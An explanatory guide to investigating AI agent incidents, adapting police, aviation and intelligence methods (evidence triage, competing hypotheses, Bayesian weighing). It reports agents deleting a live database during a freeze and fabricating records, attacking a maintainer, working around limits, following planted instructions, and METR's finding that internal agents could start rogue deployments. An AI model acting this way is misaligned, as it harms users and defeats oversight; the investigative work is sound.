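Diagnostic value ranges from 0, if all the remaining hypotheses predict the same finding, to 5, if the evidence would almost decide between them. A likelihood ratio expresses the same idea more exactly. The two probabilities range from 0 to 1. The result estimates how much useful evidence an hour's work would preserve. This rule of thumb is untested and depends on guesses, but using it requires investigators to state those guesses so that colleagues can challenge them.

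Before ranking the evidence, investigators should switch off automatic deletion, send the preservation request, and take any other steps that need only minutes and slow the loss of everything else. Once evidence is safe, they no longer need to weigh the risk of losing it and can decide what to examine first by its diagnostic value and the effort and expense involved.

### An example with five items and six hours

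Suppose a housing association's AI agent cancels 140 repair appointments on Thursday night. Staff have rebooked the urgent repairs and suspended the agent, so nobody is in danger. One investigator has six hours on Friday and can't return until Monday. Three explanations are still possible: a tenant's message contained a malicious instruction, context compaction dropped the rule that staff must approve cancellations, or the developer changed the model on Thursday evening.

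| Evidence | Diagnostic value | Chance of obtaining it | Chance of loss by Monday | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's record of which model version answered | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Session in the suspended program's memory | 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Written accounts from staff | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Runtime log on the association's servers | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
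| Booking system's log of cancellations | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The developer deletes its version record after 48 hours, but its support desk has promised a copy. The session could reveal a malicious instruction or a missing rule, but it will be lost when the hosting company restarts the server on Saturday. The company refuses to postpone the restart. The runtime log will also be gone by Monday, but the version label it holds for each answer adds little to the developer's fuller record. The booking log will be kept for 90 days, and it would look much the same under all three hypotheses.

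The investigator plans to take the first three items, which need five hours. Exporting the runtime log takes two uninterrupted hours and no longer fits, so the investigator will use the sixth hour for the booking log. The difference between the scores of 0.6 and 0.5 is too small to mean much, and another investigator might reasonably collect the runtime log instead of the staff accounts.

At the end of the first hour, the developer's lawyers overrule the support desk and refuse to share the version record. The chance of obtaining it falls to 0, and so does its score. If the investigator crossed the record off and kept the other scores, the session and the staff accounts would take four of the remaining five hours. The runtime log would still not fit in the one hour left, and nobody could recover it on Monday.

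But the refusal has made the runtime log more valuable, since its version labels are now the only evidence of a model change. The labels are less reliable than the developer's record, so the investigator raises the log's diagnostic value from 1 to 3 rather than 4. This raises the log's score to 1.5, well above the staff accounts' score. The investigator now plans to spend two hours on the session, two on the runtime log, and one on accounts from the staff who were on duty that night. The booking log can wait until Monday. The investigator also records the refusal and asks the developer to preserve the version record anyway, in case a regulator can obtain it later.

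### The police "golden hour"

*Investigation process*, the College of Policing's official guidance for police in England and Wales, calls the period immediately after a report the golden hour, when quick action can secure material that might otherwise disappear. The principle applies again whenever officers find a new scene or make an arrest. An AI investigation can also have several golden hours. For example, a new one begins when someone discovers an account the agent created.

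Within this period, officers look for fast-track actions. A shorter version of the College of Policing's guidance defines these as steps that, if taken immediately, are likely to establish important facts, preserve evidence or resolve the case early. Police therefore consider both what evidence could show and how long it will last. This is closer to the four-part score than to order of volatility alone. Officers waiting for help at a suspected major crime follow a fixed order of priorities: preserve life, preserve scenes, secure evidence, identify victims and identify suspects.

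The College also treats people as scenes that officers can contaminate, and suggests taking victims and suspects to different police buildings. AI Investigations applies similar reasoning to human witnesses, who should write their accounts separately, before discussing the event and preferably before reading the agent's output. Otherwise, one person's explanation can change what everyone else remembers.

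Killing an agent's program may erase what the agent knows, whereas arresting a suspect doesn't erase the suspect's knowledge. The operator also cannot cordon off a model on the developer's servers. The evidence behind police practice is limited too. The College of Policing acknowledges that much of the research behind its guidelines on effective investigation concerns what hinders investigations, and that it sometimes assumed the opposite practice would help. The golden hour is sensible professional advice, but this research doesn't measure how much it would improve an AI investigation.

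### Choosing which incidents to investigate deeply

A full inquiry into one of the 44 incidents METR documented could take weeks or months, but preserving the evidence usually takes hours. Investigators can therefore secure records from many incidents and decide later which to study in depth.

Investigators can start with the most severe incidents, but the damage already done is an incomplete measure of severity. The College of Policing tells police forces to consider the impact on the victim, the seriousness of the offence and the complexity of the investigation when they decide who should handle a case. It also warns that apparently minor offences can precede worse ones. For example, police often give indecent exposure a low priority, although research suggests that some offenders are at higher risk of reoffending and of committing more serious offences. An AI agent that gets around a minor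 restriction may likewise deserve more attention than the immediate damage alone would justify.

Novelty matters because investigators can learn more from a deep inquiry into behaviour that nobody has explained. In the Matplotlib incident, an agent researched and publicly attacked someone who had turned down its work. The post destroyed no data and cost no money, but it raises questions that a familiar software fault doesn't. A severe incident with a well-understood cause may need a quick repair more than a long investigation.

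An incident is more likely to recur if many other systems share the suspected weakness. The loss in Yue's inbox affected only one person, but many agents use compaction, so investigating her case could help people who have never used OpenClaw.

For near misses, investigators should ask what prevented the harm. If an agent attempts an unauthorised bank transfer and fails only because the bank's website happened to be down, the attempt deserves as much attention as a completed transfer. If an approval check blocked it, investigators would still want to know why the agent tried, but a shorter inquiry might be enough to confirm that the check would work again. A near miss may also leave better evidence than a disaster, because nobody had to destroy records to contain the damage.

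A serious incident warrants an inquiry even if access is poor and investigators have to spend much of the report explaining what they asked for and did not receive. When two incidents are equally important, it is reasonable to choose the one with better records and a more cooperative developer, since investigators are more likely to find an answer. But choosing cases this way as a general policy would reward developers for refusing access.

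## What can be taken from criminal investigation?

Once the records are safe, investigators have to interpret them and decide which others to look for. Detectives do this by setting out what they know, listing hypotheses that could explain it, and working out what each one predicts. They then look for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong, and revise the list as they learn more.

### Why incomplete evidence calls for hypotheses

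The College of Policing tells officers that they cannot gather all the material an offence generates. Physical evidence disappears, witnesses cannot be traced, and only the offender knows some of the facts. Investigators of AI incidents face similar gaps in their evidence.

Investigators may also have more evidence than they can read closely. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts. Someone who starts reading without a hypothesis still chooses where to begin and what to skip, but colleagues can't see or challenge the reasons for those choices.

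*The Making of an Expert Detective* (Fahsing, 2016) describes a case in which the police considered too few hypotheses. In September 2008, Ingemar Westlund found his wife dead beside a lake in Sweden. She had straight cuts on her chest with fragments of grass in them, and he had just been mowing the lawn with a tractor. The police concluded that something like a heavy lawnmower had killed her, and arrested him. They found no blood, hair or DNA on his mower, and in several reconstructions they never got it to climb over anything close to the size of a body.

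The police had also found animal hairs on her jacket that did not come from her dog, but nobody analysed them. A year and a half after the arrest, a forensic analyst came across a video of a moose attacking a woman in Alaska. The analyst and a specialist then found large amounts of elk (the European name for moose) saliva on the jacket, which the police had held from the start. The injuries also closely matched a pair of sample hoofs. If the police had listed an animal attack as a possibility, testing the hairs would have been an obvious step.

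### How detectives form and test hypotheses

For the first step, the College of Policing provides a table. Its rows are who, what, when, where, why and how. Its columns are for what investigators know, what they don't know, where the material conflicts and where it agrees. When material conflicts, for example if four witnesses say a suspect's car was red and a fifth disagrees, officers should establish the colour rather than simply side with the majority. A majority may be even weaker evidence in an AI case, because four reports that agree may all derive from one agent's log.

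The next step is to list possible explanations. The College advises officers to check first whether they have enough material, whether they understand it, and whether they have missed any obvious enquiries. Sunde (2022) argues in *Structured Hypothesis Development in Criminal Investigation* that police need a broad set of hypotheses before they name a suspect, because evidence that would clear an innocent person may no longer exist by then. In her method, detectives brainstorm hypotheses and then write them into an investigation plan. AI investigators should probably also list hypotheses early, since a developer may delete a session after 30 days. An early list takes little effort, and they can correct it later.

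Air accident investigators use reminders of what to check so that they don't miss a cause. *Air Safety Investigation* (Schuurman, 2023) suggests going through an aircraft's design, manufacture and operation in turn. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be how the developer trained the model, how programmers built the software around it, and how the deployer set up and used the agent.

The investigator then derives predictions. Fahsing wants detectives to ask what would follow if each hypothesis were true, and if it were false. If a mower had killed Agneta Westlund, there should have been traces of her on the machine. If an elk had killed her, there should have been traces of the animal on her clothes. Checking the mower was a good test because the result could have counted against the police's theory. The police kept their theory even though the result did count against it.

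Investigators can also use predictions to decide which enquiries are worth making. English law requires police to follow all reasonable lines of enquiry, whether they point towards or away from a suspect. In an example from the College of Policing, police arrest a burglary suspect on fingerprint evidence but do not find the stolen jewellery at his home. He may have sold, hidden or disposed of it, or left it with an accomplice. The victim may have exaggerated the loss, or the suspect may be innocent and have left his fingerprints on a legitimate visit. Officers therefore visit second-hand dealers, question associates and appeal on social media.

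In the example, officers learn that the jewellery was sold at a car boot sale. The College says that this rules out every other hypothesis, but an accomplice could have made the sale, the victim could still have added items to the list, and the suspect could still be innocent if nobody has identified the seller. The sale only shows what happened to the jewellery that the buyer received. Officers would still need to know who the seller was and which items were sold. Investigators of AI incidents can easily make the same mistake if they stop looking once they find a malicious instruction in a log.

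Detectives in the United Kingdom must record their decisions in numbered logbooks, which should show how their hypotheses changed. Dando and Ormerod (2017) analysed logs from British forces and found that they had significant limitations as an aid to decision-making. Experienced officers also differed from less experienced ones in how they used the logs to prompt and test hypotheses. Giving investigators a form with space for alternative hypotheses does not guarantee that they will think of good ones.

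Training may help. Fahsing and Karl Ask gave police officers written cases based on real ones, then counted the adequate hypotheses and investigative steps that each officer proposed. In England, accredited homicide detectives did far better than novices. In Norway, novices with a bachelor's degree did slightly better than highly experienced homicide detectives. Fahsing concludes that years of experience alone do not produce sound judgement. England's accreditation system could plausibly explain the difference, but the study compared existing groups and so could not isolate the system's effect. The study also did not measure whether officers who propose more adequate hypotheses and steps solve more cases.

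All the groups favoured hypotheses in which someone had committed a crime and a suspect was guilty. Even a trained team may therefore overlook innocent explanations, which is a reason to start from a standard list that includes them.

### Abduction and proof

Reasoning from facts to a possible explanation is called abduction, a term coined by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, uses Peirce's example of a bag of beans to distinguish it from two other kinds of reasoning:

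- **Deduction:** All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be.
- **Induction:** These beans are from this bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white. The conclusion goes beyond the sample, and the next bean could be black.
- **Abduction:** All the beans in this bag are white, and the loose beans on the table are white, so the loose beans came from the bag. This would explain their colour, but they could have come from somewhere else.

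An investigator uses abduction to form a hypothesis, deduction to work out what it predicts, and induction to judge from the results how well it holds up. Niemoczynski describes abductive hypotheses as held "on probation". On one reading of Peirce that he cites, adopting a hypothesis means only that it deserves investigation. Yue's compaction explanation has this status. It is plausible, but nobody has published a check of her session file.

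Even a clever abductive inference can be weak. In a story that Fahsing discusses, Sherlock Holmes infers that a guard dog knew the person who stole a racehorse, because the dog did not raise the alarm. But the dog may have barked without anyone hearing, or the thief may have drugged it or given it a sausage. Similarly, the absence of a malicious instruction from an AI system's logs counts against an outside attack only if the logs captured every input the model received.

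Testing can eliminate hypotheses, but Schuurman stresses that it never proves one. He gives the example of a small aircraft whose engine fails during a training flight. The instructor says the student followed the correct procedure, and the maintenance records show no outstanding faults. The weather data show icy conditions, and investigators find the carburettor's de-icing control switched off. Ice in the carburettor is the leading explanation, but neither pilot mentioned the control, and one of them could have switched it off after landing.

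According to Schuurman, when investigators say they can't rule out a cause, they mean only that they lack the evidence or the tests to exclude it, sometimes because they put their resources into a hypothesis with greater safety implications. People often take the phrase to mean that investigators suspect that cause. Schuurman counts an investigation that ends with several plausible causes as a success if it finds ways to prevent another accident. A criminal court would need more than a plausible cause to convict anyone. AI investigators should therefore decide early whether they are looking for a repair or for grounds to penalise someone, because a plausible hypothesis may justify an inexpensive repair long before it justifies a penalty.

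### Five starting hypotheses for an AI incident

The starting list in AI Investigations includes the possibility that the event did not happen as described. This is worth checking first because an agent may report a deletion that never took place. If records outside the agent's control confirm the event, the investigator can turn to the five explanations below. Faulty configuration and deliberate misuse appear separately there, rather than together as operator error, because they leave different traces.

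| Hypothesis | Traces it should leave | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction:** the model, its software or a tool failed, and the agent was not working around a limit | Error messages, missing context, a mistaken belief in the agent's reasoning, or similar failures in unrelated tasks | The agent correctly restated the limit just before breaking it, and every component worked |
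| **Faulty configuration:** settings, permissions or standing instructions led to the harm | A setting or instruction that permitted or encouraged the action, often with a recent change to it, and similar behaviour in other sessions with the same setup | The behaviour is just as frequent after someone corrects the setup |
| **Human misuse:** a person used the agent to cause harm | A request for the harmful act, a login by the person responsible, or edits to the agent's instructions | A complete record of human input contains no such request |
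| **Planted instructions:** an outsider hid commands in something the agent read | The hidden text in an email, web page, document or tool description, followed by a sudden change of activity | The agent began the harmful activity before it read the text |
| **Goal-directed departure:** the agent worked towards an end in a way its instructions ruled out | Reasoning that mentions the limit and a way around it, several methods tried after a refusal, or steps to hide the result | The agent stopped when refused, or its actions served no common end |

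None of these traces is conclusive. An agent that tries several methods after a refusal may have mistaken the refusal for a technical fault, which would be a malfunction. Two hypotheses can also be true at once, so investigators should list likely combinations too. For example, a planted instruction may succeed only because the deployer gave the agent permissions it did not need.

"Malfunction" is too broad to be a finding by itself. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking, and in the other the vehicle misidentified a stop sign. Calling both malfunctions would hide that they need different repairs. The cognitive errors that Ezell and colleagues describe are more specific. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose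 an insecure way to collect card details, or leave out error handling.

These distinctions also help separate a malfunction from a goal-directed departure. An agent that never saw a limit, or that misread it, has malfunctioned. If an agent saw the limit, described it correctly and then planned a way past it, a goal-directed departure becomes much more plausible.

AI Investigations distinguishes incidents in which an AI system acts, in which people use one to do harm, and in which someone attacks one. It treats the category as a result of the investigation, because investigators rarely know at the start which kind of incident occurred. The category can be hard to establish. In the Matplotlib incident, the agent's post attacking the maintainer is public, but nobody has reliably identified the agent's operator, and people dispute whether the agent acted on its own.

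Most of the hypotheses fit these facts. The operator may have asked for the post, or may have written a persona file (text that sets an agent's character) telling the agent to defend its work aggressively. Someone else may have planted the idea in a page the agent read. If a complete record contained no such text but contained reasoning about how to pressure the maintainer, goal-directed departure would be the strongest candidate. A simple malfunction seems less likely, since the agent researched its target and then wrote a personalised attack. However, it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

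Each of these explanations predicts much the same post, so studying the post more closely won't show which is right. The operator probably has the messages, persona file and transcript, which would settle the question. Finding the operator is therefore the most useful line of enquiry, and until someone does, investigators have to keep the list of explanations open.

### Means, motive and opportunity

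Detectives traditionally ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies the same three terms to the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. "Means" refers to the harmful actions that agents could take, "motive" to whether they might attempt them, and "opportunity" to whether an attempt could succeed given the developer's safeguards.

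Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it.

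Dividing the question this way shows which barrier is holding. Here it was the agents' limited abilities, and METR expects that barrier to weaken substantially within months. A developer that relies on it therefore needs to strengthen its monitoring and security before its agents improve.

METR's conclusion depends partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. Companies could remove or anonymise their private information, and METR noted this only when it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice.

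The three terms are less useful for a single incident in which everyone knows which agent acted. The housing association's agent clearly had the means and the opportunity to cancel the repair appointments, but neither fact helps an investigator decide whether the cause was a tenant's malicious message, compaction or a change of model.

Considering means, motive and opportunity helps more when several agents or people could have been responsible. Investigators can list every account that was active at the time and eliminate those without the necessary access or ability. The remaining accounts are only candidates, since an agent that was able and inclined to do something may still not have done it.

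### Contributing factors instead of a culprit

According to the College of Policing, the primary purpose of a criminal investigation is to identify the suspect and bring them to justice. By contrast, Schuurman describes the sole objective of an air safety investigation as preventing future accidents and incidents, so investigators look for the conditions that made the event possible, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

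One way to do this is to use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use. Ezell and colleagues describe its four levels of causes: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In Yue's case, the unsafe act was deleting her emails, and the huge inbox was a precondition. An investigator would also ask why nothing outside the agent required her approval before a deletion (supervision) and how OpenClaw's programmers decided which commands needed confirmation (organisational influences).

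Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a model that departs further from the idea that accidents result from a chain of errors. In her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. The controls can include software, operators, managers and regulators. To apply the model to a past accident, investigators use her Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). They map which people and components were supposed to control which others, then ask why each control was inadequate and why people's decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

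Investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen affect which causes they identify. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel argued this in 2009 after examining eight accident investigation manuals, each of which contained such assumptions. They summed this up as "what you look for is what you find". Organisations then tended to fix the causes that investigators had identified, so a narrow model of accidents could also limit the repairs.

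Replit's AI agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. An investigator who treats the agent as a suspect would ask whether it had understood the freeze, and whether its false statements and fabricated records were an attempt at concealment. An investigator using CAST would first ask why the agent was still able to delete the database. The freeze was evidently just an instruction, with no technical barrier to enforce it. An inquiry that considered only the agent's conduct might recommend better training and leave every other agent with the same access.

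An inquiry that considered only the controls could also miss deliberate deception. If the agent had hidden its mistake on purpose, a barrier around one database would not stop it from misleading people elsewhere. AI Investigations makes a similar criticism of the framework from Ezell and colleagues, saying that it does not cover goal-directed cases or the testing of competing hypotheses. This is partly fair. Ezell and colleagues do include agents that perform an undesirable task, such as manipulating a customer into buying a product, but they class this as a cognitive error. They don't give a procedure for telling whether the agent was pursuing a sale or had misunderstood its task.

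Investigators can use the two approaches together. They can test hypotheses to establish what the agent did and why, and then identify which control should have prevented the harm under each hypothesis that survives. If the same control is missing under several hypotheses, it is worth putting in place straight away.

### How far an AI agent resembles a suspect

Criminal law usually requires prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind as well as an act. The law has no settled way to attribute such a state to an AI model, and courts cannot punish a model as they would a person. Legal responsibility therefore falls on people and companies, and an inquiry can examine what they knew and intended as it would in any other case. An investigator who focuses on the model as the culprit may neglect to do this.

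It is also unclear what the suspect would be. The session that did the harm has ended, but the same model may be running in thousands of others, each with different instructions. Police can remove a dangerous person from the street, but suspending one agent leaves the others running. A finding applies to all the others if the fault is in the model, but may apply to none of them if the fault came from one agent's memory file.

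AI investigators have one advantage over the police, who can't repeat a crime with one detail changed. They can run a copy of the model repeatedly under reconstructed conditions and vary a single detail. Suppose that a copy makes a forbidden payment in 30 of 100 runs when its inbox contains a suspicious email, and in one of 100 when it doesn't. The email clearly makes the payment more likely, but the result doesn't prove that it caused the original payment. The result also depends on how accurately the investigators have restored the original conditions. *AI Investigations* therefore treats the findings of such tests as rates, not as facts about the event.

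Attributing motives to an agent can improve predictions. If an agent is refused access to a file and then tries three other routes to it, an investigator who describes the agent as trying to get the file will expect a fourth attempt, which a list of separate errors would not suggest. The investigator can also test this description by giving the agent the file through a permitted route and seeing whether the attempts stop. Used this way, "motive" is a claim about behaviour across situations and does not require the agent to have feelings or a conscious purpose.

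The case against speaking of an agent's motive is that people easily read too much into the word. They may picture a lasting desire that the agent carries from task to task, when a small change to the prompt might remove the behaviour. They may also reason in a circle, inferring a motive from an action and then using it to explain the same action. The agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour, even though it looks like independent evidence. Talk of motive can also let a company focus on the model's strangeness instead of its own decision to give the model broad access.

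Work on insider threats deals with people who have legitimate access to an organisation, such as employees, and who may harm it deliberately or by accident. An outsider may also trick an insider into helping, much as a planted instruction can mislead an AI agent. Security staff can compare what the person did with what they had permission to do, and limit their access, without first establishing motive or intent. AI Investigations describes this as the closest existing model for AI cases because it covers both intentional and unintentional harm.

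For an AI agent, investigators would first establish what it was permitted and instructed to do, and then record where its actions departed from this. They can then use logs and transcripts to check whether the relevant limit was in the agent's context, whether the agent continued after a correction, and whether it changed or hid any records. They could then report that an agent "tried three ways around the freeze after restating it", which is more precise than saying that it wanted to delete the database.

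The criminal investigation model needs adapting for AI agents. Investigators of human insiders can look for debts, grievances or contact with a competitor, but an AI agent has no such history. The nearest equivalent would be its training and its behaviour in earlier sessions, and the developer usually holds the records of both.

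## How are competing explanations weighed when evidence is missing?

When a developer does not share an agent's training history and earlier sessions, several explanations often fit the records available to an investigator. To choose between them, the investigator needs diagnostic evidence, which is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of CIA analyst Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness, because so many illnesses cause it.

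The likelihood ratio expresses diagnostic value as a number. The investigator estimates how probable the evidence would be if one hypothesis were true, and divides that by how probable it would be if a rival were true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence can't separate the two. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then shows how far the evidence should change the investigator's mind. In its odds form, the rule is:

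*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Real counts from the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues can be used to check how evidence changes the odds of an explanation. Of the 100 sessions, 75 lost the instruction not to act, so the odds that any one session had lost it were 3 to 1. Suppose an investigator learns that the agent in that session deleted emails. Agents deleted emails in 37% of the sessions that lost the instruction and 8% of those that kept it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. Multiplying 3 by 4.7 gives odds of about 14 to 1. This agrees with the raw counts, since 28 of the sessions with deletions had lost the instruction and 2 had kept it.

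Nobody has such counts for a real incident, so the investigator has to estimate the starting odds and the likelihoods from earlier incidents, tests of the same model or judgement. The rule can't correct a bad estimate, but it does separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In the experiment, agents that had lost the instruction deleted emails 37% of the time, while in 93% of the sessions with deletions, the agent had lost the instruction.

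### Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer thought that most analysts start with the explanation they suspect, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop looking if it does. They overlook that much of the same evidence would fit other explanations. His method, usually shortened to ACH, makes them compare all the explanations at once. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds. More than seven may be unmanageable.
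2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include assumptions, and anything that should be present if a hypothesis were true but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary. Remove evidence with no diagnostic value, but keep a separate list of it.
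5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would change if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. State in advance which future observations would change the conclusion.

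In the first step, Heuer separates disproved hypotheses from unproven ones. An analyst who drops an unproven hypothesis early will not look for evidence that might support it. Heuer's example is deception by an opponent. If the deception is well planned, an analyst should not expect to come across signs of it.

The fifth step is the most disputed. Heuer gives little weight to supporting evidence, because analysts can list many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. He regards a count of the evidence against each hypothesis as only a rough ranking, which analysts should adjust for the importance of each item. In a later version, analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), then score each hypothesis by adding up only the negative ratings.

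Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show how ranking hypotheses only by the evidence against them can go wrong. A hypothesis with four ratings of +2 and one of −2 loses to a hypothesis with three zeros, one +1 and one −1, although the evidence for the losing hypothesis is far stronger. Mandel and his colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute a general law but never prove it. One black swan refutes the general claim that all swans are white, but one awkward fact rarely refutes a claim about a single event, such as "the agent followed a planted instruction".

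### Experimental tests of ACH

American and British government handbooks recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but researchers had barely tested it before 2019. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to take a half-day ACH course before the task and told them to use the method. The other 25 worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

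Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers supplied each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability for the most likely tribe and 31% for the next. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts wrote down at the end, so the two papers describe one experiment.

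| Result | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average total of the four tribes' probabilities | 177% | 154% |
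| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

Some totals are below 25 because some analysts wrote too little for the researchers to score. The difference in average error is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The trained analysts were much better than the untrained ones at recognising useful facts, but their answers were no more accurate. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was at the start, and most of the trained analysts ignored the population shares, which mattered in this task. Only five followed their training and counted only the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment therefore tested how analysts use ACH after half a day's training, which may differ from the method Heuer designed.

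Simple arithmetic helped more than the training. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. When they also averaged the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts, the total reduction was 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Part of this gain came from smoothing out extreme figures, since averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it could not do for random numbers. An investigation team could do the same with little effort by having two or three people estimate the likelihoods separately, then adjusting and averaging their figures.

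The tribe task is much tidier than a real inquiry. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used vaguer evidence with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Participants judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang or a street artist, from phrases such as "likely" and from informants of varying reliability. This task had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each participant's judgements were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. The ACH group did no better than the group without a method.

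Two other experiments are harder to interpret. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment, with only 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose 6 of 24 questions about it. The students favoured questions that might clear the suspect, whether or not they had learned about ACH, so there was no bias for the method to reduce. The students taught ACH also do not seem to have applied it properly.

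These results give investigators no reason to expect more accurate conclusions from ACH. They are weaker evidence on whether listing hypotheses helps, because the tribe and graffiti tasks supplied the list. The evidence that listing them helps is mostly anecdotal. In *No Objections!* (2024), a conference paper on industrial accidents, an investigator recalls working alongside government agencies that thought they knew the cause within days. The investigator reached a very different conclusion by gathering evidence on several scenarios, but the abstract gives only one side of the dispute.

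It seems sensible to keep Heuer's list and matrix but replace his count with Bayes' rule. Heuer himself suggests a version in which the analyst fills each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Dhami and colleagues also recommend considering Bayesian methods, though they warn that the calculations can be complex. There is some evidence that people can learn these methods. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts estimated the probabilities of two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the alternative they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did.

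### An agent forwards a confidential file

Suppose a company's agent forwards a confidential file to an outside address, and investigators have narrowed their initial list of hypotheses to three. The agent may have followed an instruction planted in a web page, followed a user's instruction, or chosen to send the file without being asked. The investigators have no reason to favour one explanation, so they give each a starting probability of one third.

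The log of user prompts contains no request to send the file. Investigators would expect this if no user had asked, so they assign it a likelihood of 0.95 both if the agent followed a planted instruction and if it chose to send the file itself. The remaining 0.05 allows for an unrelated message that looks like a request. If a user did ask, the request must be missing from the log, and investigators put the chance of that at 0.05.

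A web page that the agent read just before it sent the file has disappeared. An attacker might well remove a page to hide what it contained, so the investigators put the probability of the page disappearing at 0.6 if the planted-instruction explanation is correct. Pages also disappear for ordinary reasons, so the investigators put it at 0.3 under each of the other explanations.

| Explanation | Starting probability | No request in the log | Page has vanished | Product | Result |
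|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.190 | 66% |
| User's instruction | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 2% |
| Agent's own choice | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.095 | 33% |

The investigators multiply the figures in each row, then divide each product by the sum of the three products, 0.29. The results add up to 101% because of rounding.

The prompt log is empty, which almost rules out the user's instruction, because an empty log is 19 times as likely under either of the other two explanations. It is equally likely under those two, so it can't distinguish between them. The planted instruction is ahead only because the page vanished, which is twice as likely under that explanation as under the remaining one.

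The investigators then learn that the website always purges such pages within a day. The page would have vanished under any of the three explanations, so its loss has a likelihood of 1 under each and no longer affects the result. The planted instruction and the agent's own choice now each have a probability of about 49%, and the user's instruction has a probability of 3%.

The next test should separate the two leading explanations, which rereading the prompt log is unlikely to do. The investigators should look for the text of the page as the agent received it, which may survive in the transcript's tool call results. Suppose they estimate a 90% chance of finding a hidden instruction in that text if one caused the incident, and a 2% chance if not. Finding one would raise the probability that a planted instruction was the cause from 49% to 98%, and finding none would lower it to 9%. A copy from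 a public web archive would be weaker evidence, because a website can show different versions of a page to different visitors. If no copy survives, the investigators can check whether the agent started preparing to send the file before it opened the page.

This calculation assumes that the two items of evidence are independent under each explanation. That assumption fails if an intruder both removed the page and edited the prompt log. People easily overlook such connections. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which ACH users rated two perfectly correlated items as though they were separate evidence. Investigators should likewise treat reports that derive from the same log as one item of evidence.

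The percentages also have to add up to 100 even if the true explanation isn't on the list. Investigators can add a line for "something else" with a modest starting probability. Its likelihoods will be hard to estimate, but readers will see that the list may be incomplete.

### When missing evidence counts

As the vanished page illustrates, missing evidence favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely to be missing if that explanation is true. This rule applies both when a whole record is gone and when a surviving record lacks an expected entry.

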